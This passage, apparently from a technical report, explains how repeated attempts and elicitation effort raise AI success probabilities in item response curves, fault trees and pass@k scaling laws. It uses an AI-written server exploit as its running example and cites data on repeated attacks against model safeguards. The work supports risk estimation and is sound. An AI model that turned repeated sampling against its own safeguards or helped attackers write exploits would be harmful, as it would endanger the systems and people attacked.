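# How repeated attempts and elicitation effort change AI success probabilities in item response and risk models

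## Attempts, success probabilities and item response curves

An item response curve gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task, as a function of the test-taker's ability. Educational testers developed these curves for exam questions, and AI evaluators now fit them to language models' test results, treating each model as a test-taker. Risk analysts need the same kind of probability. To estimate how often AI-assisted cyberattacks might succeed, for instance, they need the probability that an AI system succeeds at each step it would carry out. They can use test results to estimate these probabilities, but a test usually gives the system only one or a few tries under a single setup. People outside the test can try as many times as their budget allows, pay for longer runs, build better tools around the model or train it further. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's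 capabilities elicitation, and more of it can raise the probability of success.

Suppose testers run a model 100 times on one task, writing a working exploit for a known flaw in some server software, and it succeeds once. An analyst is drawing a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to its causes, and must enter a single probability in a box at the bottom labelled "model produces working exploit". The test result gives an estimate of 0.01 for one run. But an attacker who runs the model 100 times, and who can tell a working exploit from a broken one, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, provided that every run has the same 1% chance and no run affects another. With 500 runs the chance passes 99%. The 1% is also uncertain, because one success in 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

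### Attempts and pass@k

An attempt is one run of the system at a task, from a fresh start to a stopping point, under a stated budget and setup. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A run starts fresh if it carries nothing over from earlier runs. A model that writes code, reads the error message and repairs the code ten times within one run has made one attempt. The budget is typically a cap on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The setup includes the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model memory and lets it act in a loop.

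Success rates also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the configurations with the most and least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for coding agents. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the setup.

An attempt counts as a success if it passes a verifier, which can be a test suite, a second model, or a real-world result, such as whether an exploit opens the server. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes from what it achieves. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation is in the database. Verifiers sometimes pass failed attempts and fail successful ones. In one case from Anthropic's guide, Opus 4.5 failed a test even though it had found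 a loophole in an airline's policy and served the customer better than the test's designers had foreseen. According to the guide, when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. The single success in the exploit example at least shows that the task can be passed.

The same model can fail a task 99 times and succeed once because its text is generated partly at random. For each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible option, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual draw early on can change the rest of the run, and in a long run with tools the differences accumulate because the result of each command affects the next step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and models are then often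 deterministic, as Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science*. A fully deterministic model in an unchanging environment would always succeed or always fail at a given task, so running it again would not change the result.

With randomness present, each task has its own single-attempt success rate, p, which evaluators also write as pass@1. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

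pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this formula requires independent attempts with the same p each time. This excludes methods that adjust later attempts based on earlier ones, such as code repair guided by error messages or attacks on a model's safeguards that adapt to each refusal.

Evaluators also use the name pass@k for the expected fraction of a set of tasks that the model solves within k attempts. This double use causes trouble because the average pass@1 isn't enough to compute the average at larger k, which also depends on how p varies from task to task. Suppose a model has an average pass@1 of 50% on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). If every task has p = 0.5, the model is expected to solve 99.9% of them within ten attempts. If it always solves half the tasks and never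 solves the rest, it solves 50% however many attempts it gets.

Real benchmarks do differ in this way. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set, "Penguins in a Table", consists of word problems about small tables of data; the other, "Formal Fallacies", asks whether an argument is valid. The models answered each Penguins question more consistently, while their performance differed more from one Penguins question to the next. On Formal Fallacies they were likelier to change their answer to the same question, so a second try has more chance of turning a failure into a success there. (With only two possible answers, of course, a user who cannot check them gains nothing from having seen both.)

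### The Rasch and two-parameter curves

Item response theory deals with a problem that a plain percentage score cannot handle: two pupils who sat different exams may have the same score and very different abilities. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model in 1960, in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. It gives every test-taker an ability θ and every task a difficulty b, on one common scale, and sets

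p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In the Rasch model the odds are e^(θ − b), so their natural logarithm, the logit, is θ − b. One logit of extra ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every task. Adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties leaves every probability unchanged, so only the difference between θ and b is meaningful.

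The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task:

p = σ(a(θ − b)).

When a is high, the curve is steep, so a small difference in ability separates those who nearly always succeed from those who nearly always fail. The Rasch model sets a = 1. For multiple-choice tests, evaluators sometimes add a third parameter, the minimum probability of success from guessing, which would be about 25% with four options.

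| θ − b | p if a = 0.5 | p if a = 1 | p if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The exploit task, with its 1 success in 100, is in the top row under a = 1, where its difficulty is 4.6 logits above the model's ability. One more logit of ability would raise p from 1% to 2.7%, while the same increase would take a model at θ = b from 50% to 73%. The first gain is only 1.7 percentage points, but it nearly triples the probability, and ratios matter to an analyst who multiplies small probabilities together. With a steeper slope of a = 2, a pass rate of 1% would put the task only 2.3 logits above the model, and one more logit of ability would raise p to about 7%.

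To estimate these parameters, evaluators assume local independence, which means that once ability and the tasks' parameters are given, success on one task carries no information about success on another. The probability of a whole answer sheet is then the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Two questions about the same passage can violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage is likely to get both wrong. Local independence concerns different tasks, while the assumption behind pass@k concerns repeated attempts at the same task, and either can hold without the other.

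The probability from a fitted curve may also differ from the per-run success rate used in pass@k. Suppose evaluators have recorded one answer per model per question, and the curve gives p = 0.5. The model might answer that question correctly on half of its runs, or it might be deterministic and get the same half of the questions at that difficulty right every time. Truong and Koyejo list determinism among the differences between AI models and human test-takers, and note that it changes what the probabilities mean. Putting a fitted p into the pass@k formula assumes that all the randomness in p comes from variation between runs.

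Item response models have spread through AI evaluation largely because they save money. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then chose questions to match each new model's ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this gave more valid and less noisy results than random selection did, with one fiftieth of the questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, applied the method to safety tests. It covered eight benchmarks and 192 models, and found that for several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for the full set.

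Both groups also found limits to using a single θ. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from fitting one ability across all six benchmarks than from fitting each benchmark separately, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and contextual harm) to explain most of the variation between models. An ability estimate from a mathematics benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of a model's position on an item response curve for exploit writing.

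Analysts can trust some item parameters more than others. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted curves to the results of about 100 models on translated benchmarks. They compared how school mathematics problems ranked across 11 languages under the two-parameter model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. The low agreement on discrimination makes it harder to project how fast p will rise, because discrimination is the slope that determines how much p rises with each logit of ability. Human judgment cannot easily replace fitted difficulties either. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and the questions' difficulty for 22 language models.

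### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down through its possible causes. Engineers in the nuclear industry made it a standard tool, and the usual reference is still the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). The lowest level consists of basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. A draft guide by BSEE (2017), the US agency for offshore drilling safety, describes this as the level at which the data enter. Gates connect the events. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all of its inputs occur, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities when the inputs are independent. An OR gate needs just one input, and analysts usually add the probabilities, which is close enough when they are small.

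In the NASA training course *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Siriwardana calculates the failure probability of a small fluid system. The system fails if its pump fails, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if its tank or either of two check valves fails, each with a probability of 1 in a million or less. It also fails if at least one valve fails in each of two lines. Each line has two valves, and each valve fails with probability 1 in 1,000, so four pairs of valve failures can disable the system, each with a probability of 1 in a million. The total is about 16 in a million, mostly from the pump.

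The shortcut of adding probabilities at an OR gate fails when an AI system gets many tries. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would sum to a probability of 1, but the exact chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. (The exact rule for an OR gate with k identical, independent inputs is the formula for pass@k.) Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer. Siriwardana warns that similar components often fail together from a shared cause, more often than the product of their separate probabilities would suggest. Two steps of an attack that rely on the same model are linked in much the same way. If an analyst thinks the model's success rate is equally likely to be 1% at both steps or 19% at both, the average for one step is 10%, but the chance of passing both is 1.8% rather than 1%.

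An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with an initiating event, such as a pipe break or an attempted intrusion, and branching wherever a safeguard works or fails until every path reaches an end state. In NRC's *Event tree*, a definition from the US nuclear regulator, the paths end in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. Analysts often combine the two diagrams, using a fault tree to work out the probability of each branch. The initiating event has a frequency, the number of occurrences in a defined interval, which can exceed 1, unlike a probability. The NRC's glossary of risk terms lists frequency and probability among the terms that people sometimes use incorrectly. Suppose attackers attempt 20 intrusions a year, the exploit works with probability 0.01, and the defenders miss the intrusion half the time. The expected number of successful intrusions is 20 × 0.01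 × 0.5 = 0.1 a year, or one per decade. If the exploit works with probability 0.63 instead, the expected number is 6.3 a year.

AI risk modellers have adopted both diagrams. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) bases its estimates on factors that include the number of actors, the number of attack attempts per actor per year and the probability that an attack succeeds. An attack attempt here is an action against a victim, and it may involve one run of a model or several hundred.

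The analyst with the exploit task therefore has two open questions. The first is whether extra effort adds the same number of logits regardless of the task and the starting value of p. If it does, adding a constant to θ would convert test results into forecasts for a determined user; otherwise, no single constant would work. The second is whether the tree should use the probability that one attempt succeeds or the probability that an attacker succeeds before giving up.

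## What repeated attempts do to an item response curve

Running the same model again is the simplest kind of extra effort. On a single task with a fixed p and independent attempts, its effect is a matter of arithmetic. The two-parameter curve gives p = σ(x), where x = a(θ − b), and 1 − σ(x) equals 1/(1 + e^x). Putting this into the formula for pass@k gives the probability of at least one success, P_k, as a function of ability:

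P_k = 1 − (1 − σ(a(θ − b)))^k = 1 − (1 + e^x)^−k.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, average this expression over questions to forecast pass@k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested whether single tasks behave this way, using existing records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of attacks on models' safeguards with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem and prompt, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. These attempts were independent by design, so the result is not evidence about users who learn between attempts.

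| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | ≈100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | ≈100% | ≈100% |

While P_k is small, making ten times as many attempts raises it almost tenfold. Once k reaches 1/p, P_k is about 63% (somewhat more if p is large), and another tenfold increase in attempts makes success nearly certain.

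### When k attempts amount to a shift of ln k

Making k attempts does not simply add ln k to a model's ability, so an analyst cannot just slide the fitted curve to the left by that amount. The formula for P_k is published, but the results on shifts below are original derivations from it, with the main steps shown.

Multiplying out the formula gives P_k = kp − [k(k − 1)/2]p² + …, which is close to kp as long as kp, the expected number of successes, is small. If kp is below 0.1, the approximation is off by about 5% at most. A small p isn't enough by itself if k is large. At low p the logistic curve is also close to an exponential, σ(x) ≈ e^x, and therefore

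P_k ≈ k e^x = e^(x + ln k).

This is the lower end of the single-attempt curve with ln k added to x. Since x = a(θ − b), the curve moves left along the ability axis by (ln k)/a.

That lets us convert between ability and attempts. When a = 1, a model that is one logit weaker needs about 2.7 times as many attempts (a factor of e) to reach the same small P_k. Doubling the attempts has the same effect as adding 0.69 logits of ability, and a tenfold increase has the same effect as adding 2.3. The conversion depends heavily on the slope. One unit of ability has the same effect as multiplying attempts by 7.4 if a = 2, but only by 1.6 if a = 0.5. Going from one attempt to a hundred is therefore equivalent to adding 2.3 units of ability on the steep curve and 9.2 on the shallow one. Dhar and colleagues found that fitted discriminations are unstable, so a conversion based on them needs wide error bars.

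A given gain in ability also replaces a smaller multiple of attempts as the task gets easier. The log of the failure probability is ln(1 − P_k) = −k ln(1 + e^x), so two models have the same P_k when k ln(1 + e^x) is the same for both. With a = 1, one more logit of ability has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by 2.7 for a model that starts at p = 1%, by 1.9 for one that starts at 50%, and by 1.4 for one that starts at 90%.

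Over the whole curve, the logistic shape is lost. To find the new 50% point, set P_k = ½. Then (1 + e^x)^k = 2, which gives

x = ln(2^(1/k) − 1).

For one attempt this is 0. For 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts it is −2.63, −4.97 and −7.27, whereas ln k is 2.30, 4.61 and 6.91. The 50% point thus moves further than ln k, by an extra amount that settles at about 0.37 logits. The curve also gets steeper there. Its slope at any point is k(1 − P_k)σ(x), which at the 50% point rises from 0.25 for one attempt to 0.335 for ten, and approaches (ln 2)/2, or 0.347. (These figures are for a = 1. For other values, divide the shifts by a and multiply the slopes by it.)

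Other points on the curve move by other amounts. For 100 attempts, where ln k is 4.61, the shifts are:

| Success probability | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the left, in logits | 4.61 | 4.66 | 4.97 | 5.96 | 7.65 |

The curve's steepest point does follow the rule exactly for every k. It lies where σ(x) = 1/(k + 1), which is x = −ln k. But the success probability at that point rises from 50% for one attempt to 61% for ten, and approaches 63% as k grows.

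The simple shift understates the chance of success whenever k exceeds 1. Adding ln k to a logit multiplies the odds by k, so the shifted curve gives a failure probability of 1/(1 + k × odds), which is larger than the true value of 1/(1 + odds)^k. For the exploit task with p = 0.01, the shift gives a 50% chance of success after 100 attempts, when the true figure is 63%, and 83% after 500, when the true figure is 99.3%. The understatement is largest, at about 20 percentage points, when the shifted estimate is roughly 72% and the true figure is 92%.

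In many estimates of attack risk, an error of that size would be small compared with the uncertainty in p, but it is serious for anyone who needs to know the chance that the attacker fails. After 500 attempts at the exploit task, the shifted curve gives a 17% chance of failure, about 25 times the correct 0.7%.

### The scale on which the shift is exact

The mismatch comes from measuring in logits. Since ln(1 − P_k) = k ln(1 − p), reversing the sign and taking logarithms once more gives

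ln(−ln(1 − P_k)) = ln k + ln(−ln(1 − p)).

The complementary log-log of a single-attempt success probability p is ln(−ln(1 − p)). Making k independent attempts adds exactly ln k to this value, for any p and any item response curve. An analyst who has a single-attempt success rate can therefore calculate the probability of at least one success in k attempts without estimating ability or difficulty.

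The shift is also an exact shift in ability only if the single-attempt curve follows this scale. *Parsimonious asymmetric item response theory modeling with the complementary log-log link* (Shim, Bonifay and Wiedermann, 2022) studies an item response model that does, with p = 1 − exp(−exp(θ − b)), and derives that one more unit on this scale raises the failure probability to the power e. By the same reasoning, ln k more units raise it to the power k, as do k independent attempts. (The step from one unit to ln k is again original algebra.) For a task with this kind of curve, an evaluator who saw only final success rates could not tell k attempts from ln k units of extra ability.

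The logistic and complementary log-log curves are hard to tell apart when single-attempt success rates are low, as they may currently be for most dangerous tasks. Shim and colleagues describe the curves as closely aligned below a probability of about 20%. Above that, the complementary log-log curve climbs faster, and it is steepest at 63.2% instead of 50%. The evidence for their model comes from simulations and from educational and psychological testing, so showing that it fits language models would require separate data. An analyst with logistic curves could make the rule hold for one task by stretching the ability scale, but tasks of different difficulty would each need a different stretch.

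### Success in every attempt

Some users need the system to succeed every time. The probability of success in all k attempts, which evaluators write as pass^k, is

σ(x)^k = (1 + e^−x)^−k.

The pass^k curve, which gives the probability that all k attempts succeed, is the mirror image of P_k. Its 50% point moves to the right by the same 2.63, 4.97 and 7.27 logits for 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. A model with p = 0.9 has only a 35% chance of ten successes in a row, and it needs p = 0.933 for a 50% chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as measuring whether retries can turn failure into success, and pass^k as measuring whether success is reproducible. Pass^k also assumes independent attempts, as *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, notes.

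The share of tasks a model solves at least once can be much higher than the share it solves every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 language models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.70% on single attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% of them all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 66.50% on single attempts to 47.53% for all 20. If p were 0.665 on every task, it would be expected to solve only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. The actual figure is much higher because p varies between tasks.

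Models can rank differently depending on whether success means solving a task at least once or on every attempt. In one setting of *Bank-World*, with 25 tasks and eight attempts at each, the Grok model solved 20 tasks at least once and the Opus model solved 17, but Opus passed six tasks on all eight attempts and Grok passed one. The figures are imprecise with so few tasks, but they show that a ranking by reliability is a poor guide to what a user could achieve with repeated attempts.

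*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass@k an optimistic bound on an agent's capabilities and pass^k a pessimistic one. That is a fair description for a company that wants refunds processed correctly. But for an attacker who can recognise a working exploit and has time for k attempts, P_k is the probability of getting one.

The all-k formula can still matter to that attacker if the attack has several steps. Suppose ten steps must all succeed and each has p = 0.5. A single pass succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and ten independent passes from the beginning raise this to about 1%. If the attacker can instead retry each step up to ten times before moving on, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 99% of the time.

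### Asymmetric curves in psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study testing, have used both of these curves for years, mostly to describe a single answer to a single question. The ordinary logistic curve is symmetric, meaning it looks the same when rotated 180 degrees around its 50% point. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, argued that symmetric curves can order test-takers' abilities in a way that is inconsistent with the difficulty of the questions. Samejima instead proposed raising the logistic curve to a positive power, σ(x)^ξ. When ξ is a whole number k, this is the formula for success in all k attempts.

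Bolfarine and Bazan added the reflected version in *Bayesian Estimation of the Logistic Positive Exponent IRT Model* (2010). *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory* (2019) writes it as one minus a power of the failure probability, 1 − (1 − σ(x))^ε, which equals P_k when ε = k. Bolfarine and Bazan fitted both forms to a mathematics test from Peruvian public schools, where they seemed to fit better than the other models compared. In such data the exponent can be any positive number, so it is not a literal count of attempts. Samejima interpreted it as the complexity of a question, which grows with the number of steps a test-taker must get right.

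*Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Bolt, Lee and colleagues, 2018) comes close to testing this interpretation experimentally. In a computer-based certification test, 648 people saw answer options one at a time and had to accept or reject each. They passed a question only if they correctly judged every option they saw. The software chose the order of the options at random, so some people faced more options than others on the same question. For every question, the fitted exponent rose with the number of options. On one question, it was 0.44 with one option, 0.74 with two, 1.11 with three and 2.30 with four.

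If every option were an equal and independent hurdle, the exponent would grow in proportion to the number of options and reach about 1.8 with four. A model with that restriction fitted worse than one that let each exponent vary, which is reasonable because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An exponent estimated from test data is therefore only a rough count of steps.

In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Item Response Functions*, Lord (1984) looked for curves that keep their mathematical form when tasks are combined, so that the same form would describe two questions and a third that a person can answer only by knowing the answers to both. Lord also derived the corresponding model for a third question that requires knowing either answer. Logistic curves don't keep their form under repeated attempts, since P_k is no longer logistic once k exceeds 1. Complementary log-log curves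 do, and *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) connects their asymmetry to questions that people can answer in more than one way.

The exponent is difficult to estimate from data. Huang, Bolt and Lyu (2024), in *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF*, report that estimates of Samejima's exponent are often hard to separate from estimates of difficulty. The ln k result shows why the reflected curve has the same problem. Where p is low, using an exponent of k gives nearly the same probabilities as making the task (ln k)/a easier. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, add that asymmetry is easy to miss because stretching the ability scale can compensate for it.

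AI evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by recording how many attempts each model had. They can then fix the exponent at k instead of estimating it, which Bolfarine and Bazan describe as the easier problem. If they mix one-attempt and ten-attempt results without labeling them, the effect of the extra attempts will appear in the fitted curves as higher model ability or an easier task.

### The guessing floor

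In the three-parameter model, the minimum probability of success from guessing, c, puts a floor under the curve:

p = c + (1 − c)σ(x).

The failure probability is then 1 − p = (1 − c)(1 − σ(x)). In other words, an attempt fails only if the test-taker neither solves the task nor guesses the answer. After k independent attempts,

P_k = 1 − (1 − c)^k (1 − σ(x))^k,

so the floor rises to 1 − (1 − c)^k. With four answer options and c = 25%, pure guessing succeeds 44% of the time within two attempts, 76% within five and 94% within ten. Someone who hears after each guess that it was wrong does better still, since they can cross that option off and will be right by the fourth. Those attempts are no longer independent. *A family of sequential item response models* offers models for multiple-choice tests with several attempts, which also take account of test-takers' partial knowledge.

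On multiple-choice questions, then, a high P_k is weak evidence of ability. A guessing floor also changes how much ability extra attempts are worth. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time on each of two tasks, on the first because it is 4.6 logits too hard and on the second because a guess works once in 100 tries. A hundred attempts raise P_k to 63% on both. One more logit of ability, with a = 1, raises p to 2.7% on the first task but may leave it almost unchanged on the second. We can therefore calculate the effect of retries from a single model's success rate, but not how much ability they are worth.

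The constant floor is a simplification. Shim and colleagues point out that able test-takers guess better than weak ones because they can rule out some of the options. They propose an asymmetric curve that captures this without a separate guessing parameter. Fitting c by default could therefore count educated guesses as blind luck, when a model with no relevant ability would have only the blind luck.

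Open-ended tasks usually have much lower floors. Dhar and colleagues found that adding a guessing parameter hardly changed which school mathematics problems were most informative, which they suggest could be because guessing rates were near zero. The parameter mattered more on multiple-choice questions. Even with a low floor, guessing can succeed over many attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a uniformly random guess is right once in 1,000 tries, and 1,000 independent guesses have a 63% chance of including it. A random string of 20 lower-case letters matches a given one about once in 2 × 10^28 tries, far more than anyone could realistically make. Writing a working exploit is closer to the second case.

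For tasks like that, a weak verifier is a likelier source of lucky passes. If a test suite wrongly accepts one failed exploit in 1,000, a model with no ability to write exploits has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 1,000 attempts, but the accepted code still won't open the server. Testers can check for either kind of floor by running a much weaker model on the same task many times. If it passes about as often as the strong one, the passes probably come more from luck or verifier errors than from ability.

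## Why scaling laws for repeated sampling depend on the spread of task difficulty

The formulas so far describe a single task, but published results on repeated attempts are mostly averages over a benchmark, and these averages behave differently. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several math and programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects, the limit was 250 attempts per issue, each a full run of a coding agent. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

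If every issue had p = 0.159, ten attempts would solve 82% of them, and the chance that any of the 300 remained unsolved after 250 attempts would be less than one in a quadrillion. But 44% remained unsolved, so the issues must differ widely in p. The same holds for much weaker models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, whereas equal p would have given roughly 86%.

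Brown and colleagues found that the averages often follow a simple rule:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ A k^−r,

where A and r are constants for a given model and benchmark. This is a power law, which means that multiplying k by a fixed factor always divides the left-hand side by a fixed factor. (They write the exponent as b, which here stands for difficulty.) The rule is approximate, and it fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems for a computer proof checker.

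These percentages assume a good verifier. On MATH, a set of word problems without an automatic checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got at least one right answer on 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and on 98.44% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing one final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

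### How exponential curves add up to a power law

On a single task, the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of attempts k, which is faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slower decline of the average across tasks to the mix of task difficulties. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the tasks whose per-attempt success probability p is well above 1/k, and probably not those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k, and how fast it falls depends on how many tasks have a very small p.

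Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves roughly one more group, which halves the unsolved share. The unsolved share of the whole benchmark therefore follows a power law with r = 0.30, even though the unsolved share within each group falls exponentially.

Schaeffer and colleagues state the general condition in two theorems about the density f(p), which describes how thickly the tasks are spread along the scale of p. The first says that a power law in the density near zero is sufficient. If f(p) ≈ A p^(r−1) for small p, with r > 0, then for large k

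−ln(pass@k) ≈ A Γ(r) k^−r.

Here Γ(r) is a constant, the value at r of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. By the second theorem, the condition is also necessary. If −ln(pass@k) ≈ B k^−r for large k, then, under mild regularity conditions, f(p) ≈ [B/Γ(r)] p^(r−1) near zero.

The first theorem takes only a few steps. The average failure probability is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^−kp, which is negligible unless p is comparable to 1/k or smaller. In that region, f(p) is close to A p^(r−1). Substituting u = kp takes a factor of k^−r outside the integral and leaves A times the integral of u^(r−1) e^−u, which is A Γ(r). (The rough argument about tasks with p below 1/k gives the same answer to within about 11% when r is below 1.)

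The exponent r measures how strongly tasks are concentrated near p = 0. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). When r is below 1, the density of tasks rises without limit as p approaches 0, and the unsolved share falls slowly. Halving it takes about seven times as many attempts when r = 0.35, and over 300 times as many when r = 0.12.

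A power law requires enough very hard tasks. If every task has the same p, or if no task has p below some positive minimum, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially too. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds an intermediate case, in which the density of p extends to zero but shrinks so rapidly there that the unsolved share still falls faster than any power of k. In data on attacks against models' safeguards, one model was an exception to the power law. Attacks on it succeeded on every prompt within the budget, and their failure rate fell faster than a power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues explain by the lack of very hard prompts.

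Tasks that a model can never pass have the opposite effect, because they make the unsolved share level off above zero. Sometimes a model fails such a task because the test itself is faulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at only one of 128 school mathematics problems, and Brown and colleagues found that the answer key for that problem was wrong.

A real benchmark has a finite number of tasks, so its power law holds only up to some number of attempts. With 128 solvable problems, the one with the smallest per-attempt success probability p eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. After that, the average failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

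The theorems also describe what happens once a model has solved nearly every task, a point many experiments never reach. There, −ln(pass@k) and the unsolved share, 1 − pass@k, are almost equal, but before that point the two measures give different exponents. Between 1 and 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, −ln(pass@k) falls from 1.84 to 0.58, an average exponent of 0.21, while the unsolved share falls from 84% to 44%, an average exponent of 0.12. The model would solve 75% of the issues after about 7,000 attempts if the first trend continued, but would need about 31,000 if the second did.

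Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks may have such a tail because designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, or because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat power law. Neither reason would apply to the targets an attacker faces. The exponent also depends on both the model and the set of tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimated it from the unsolved share as 0.12 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite and 0.34 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. An analyst who applies an exponent from one benchmark to a different set of tasks is mostly guessing. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem only partly determine the distribution of p, however many problems there are, so the tail is hard to estimate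 even on the original benchmark.

### Levi's model and a rival explanation

In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already derived a power law by assuming that failure probability varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The success probability p then also follows a Beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(r−1)(1 − p)^(s−1), where r and s set the shape. Near zero this behaves like p^(r−1), so r is again the power law's exponent. Levi multiplies the result by a ceiling to allow for tasks the AI never solves.

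The model fitted the curves from Brown and colleagues well, with r typically around 0.35 and s between 2 and 20. Since the mean of p is r/(r + s), these values imply average single-attempt success rates of roughly 2% to 15%, before applying the ceiling.

Levi also fitted a second model, in which all tasks are equally hard but the attempts are correlated. There, k attempts are worth only

k_eff = 1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/k^κ

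independent ones. With κ = 0 every attempt counts in full, and with κ = 1 a hundred attempts are worth about 5.2. This model matched the same data well at large k. It is easy to see why in the case κ = 1: k_eff grows like ln k, and a failure probability raised to the power ln k is itself a power of k.

A benchmark average therefore cannot show by itself whether tasks differ in difficulty or attempts are correlated, but results for individual tasks can. If correlated attempts were responsible, each task would show the same slow improvement as the average. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found exponential improvement on each task, which favors a spread of difficulty, at least when each attempt starts fresh.

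### The power law in item response terms

The condition on p can also be written as a condition on difficulty. The derivation here is original algebra. Under the two-parameter curve, a task much too hard for the model has p ≈ e^(a(θ − b)). This falls below 1/k when b is greater than θ + (ln k)/a. If all tasks have the same discrimination, the unsolved share after k attempts is therefore close to the share of tasks harder than

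θ + (ln k)/a.

Making k attempts raises this threshold by (ln k)/a, the same amount by which it shifts the curve for a single hard task. The number of additional tasks that fall below the threshold as it rises depends on the upper tail of the difficulty distribution.

Suppose the tail is exponential, so that the share of tasks harder than t is K e^(−λt) when t is large. The rate λ says how quickly hard tasks thin out. Substituting the threshold for t gives

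unsolved share ≈ K e^(−λθ) k^(−λ/a).

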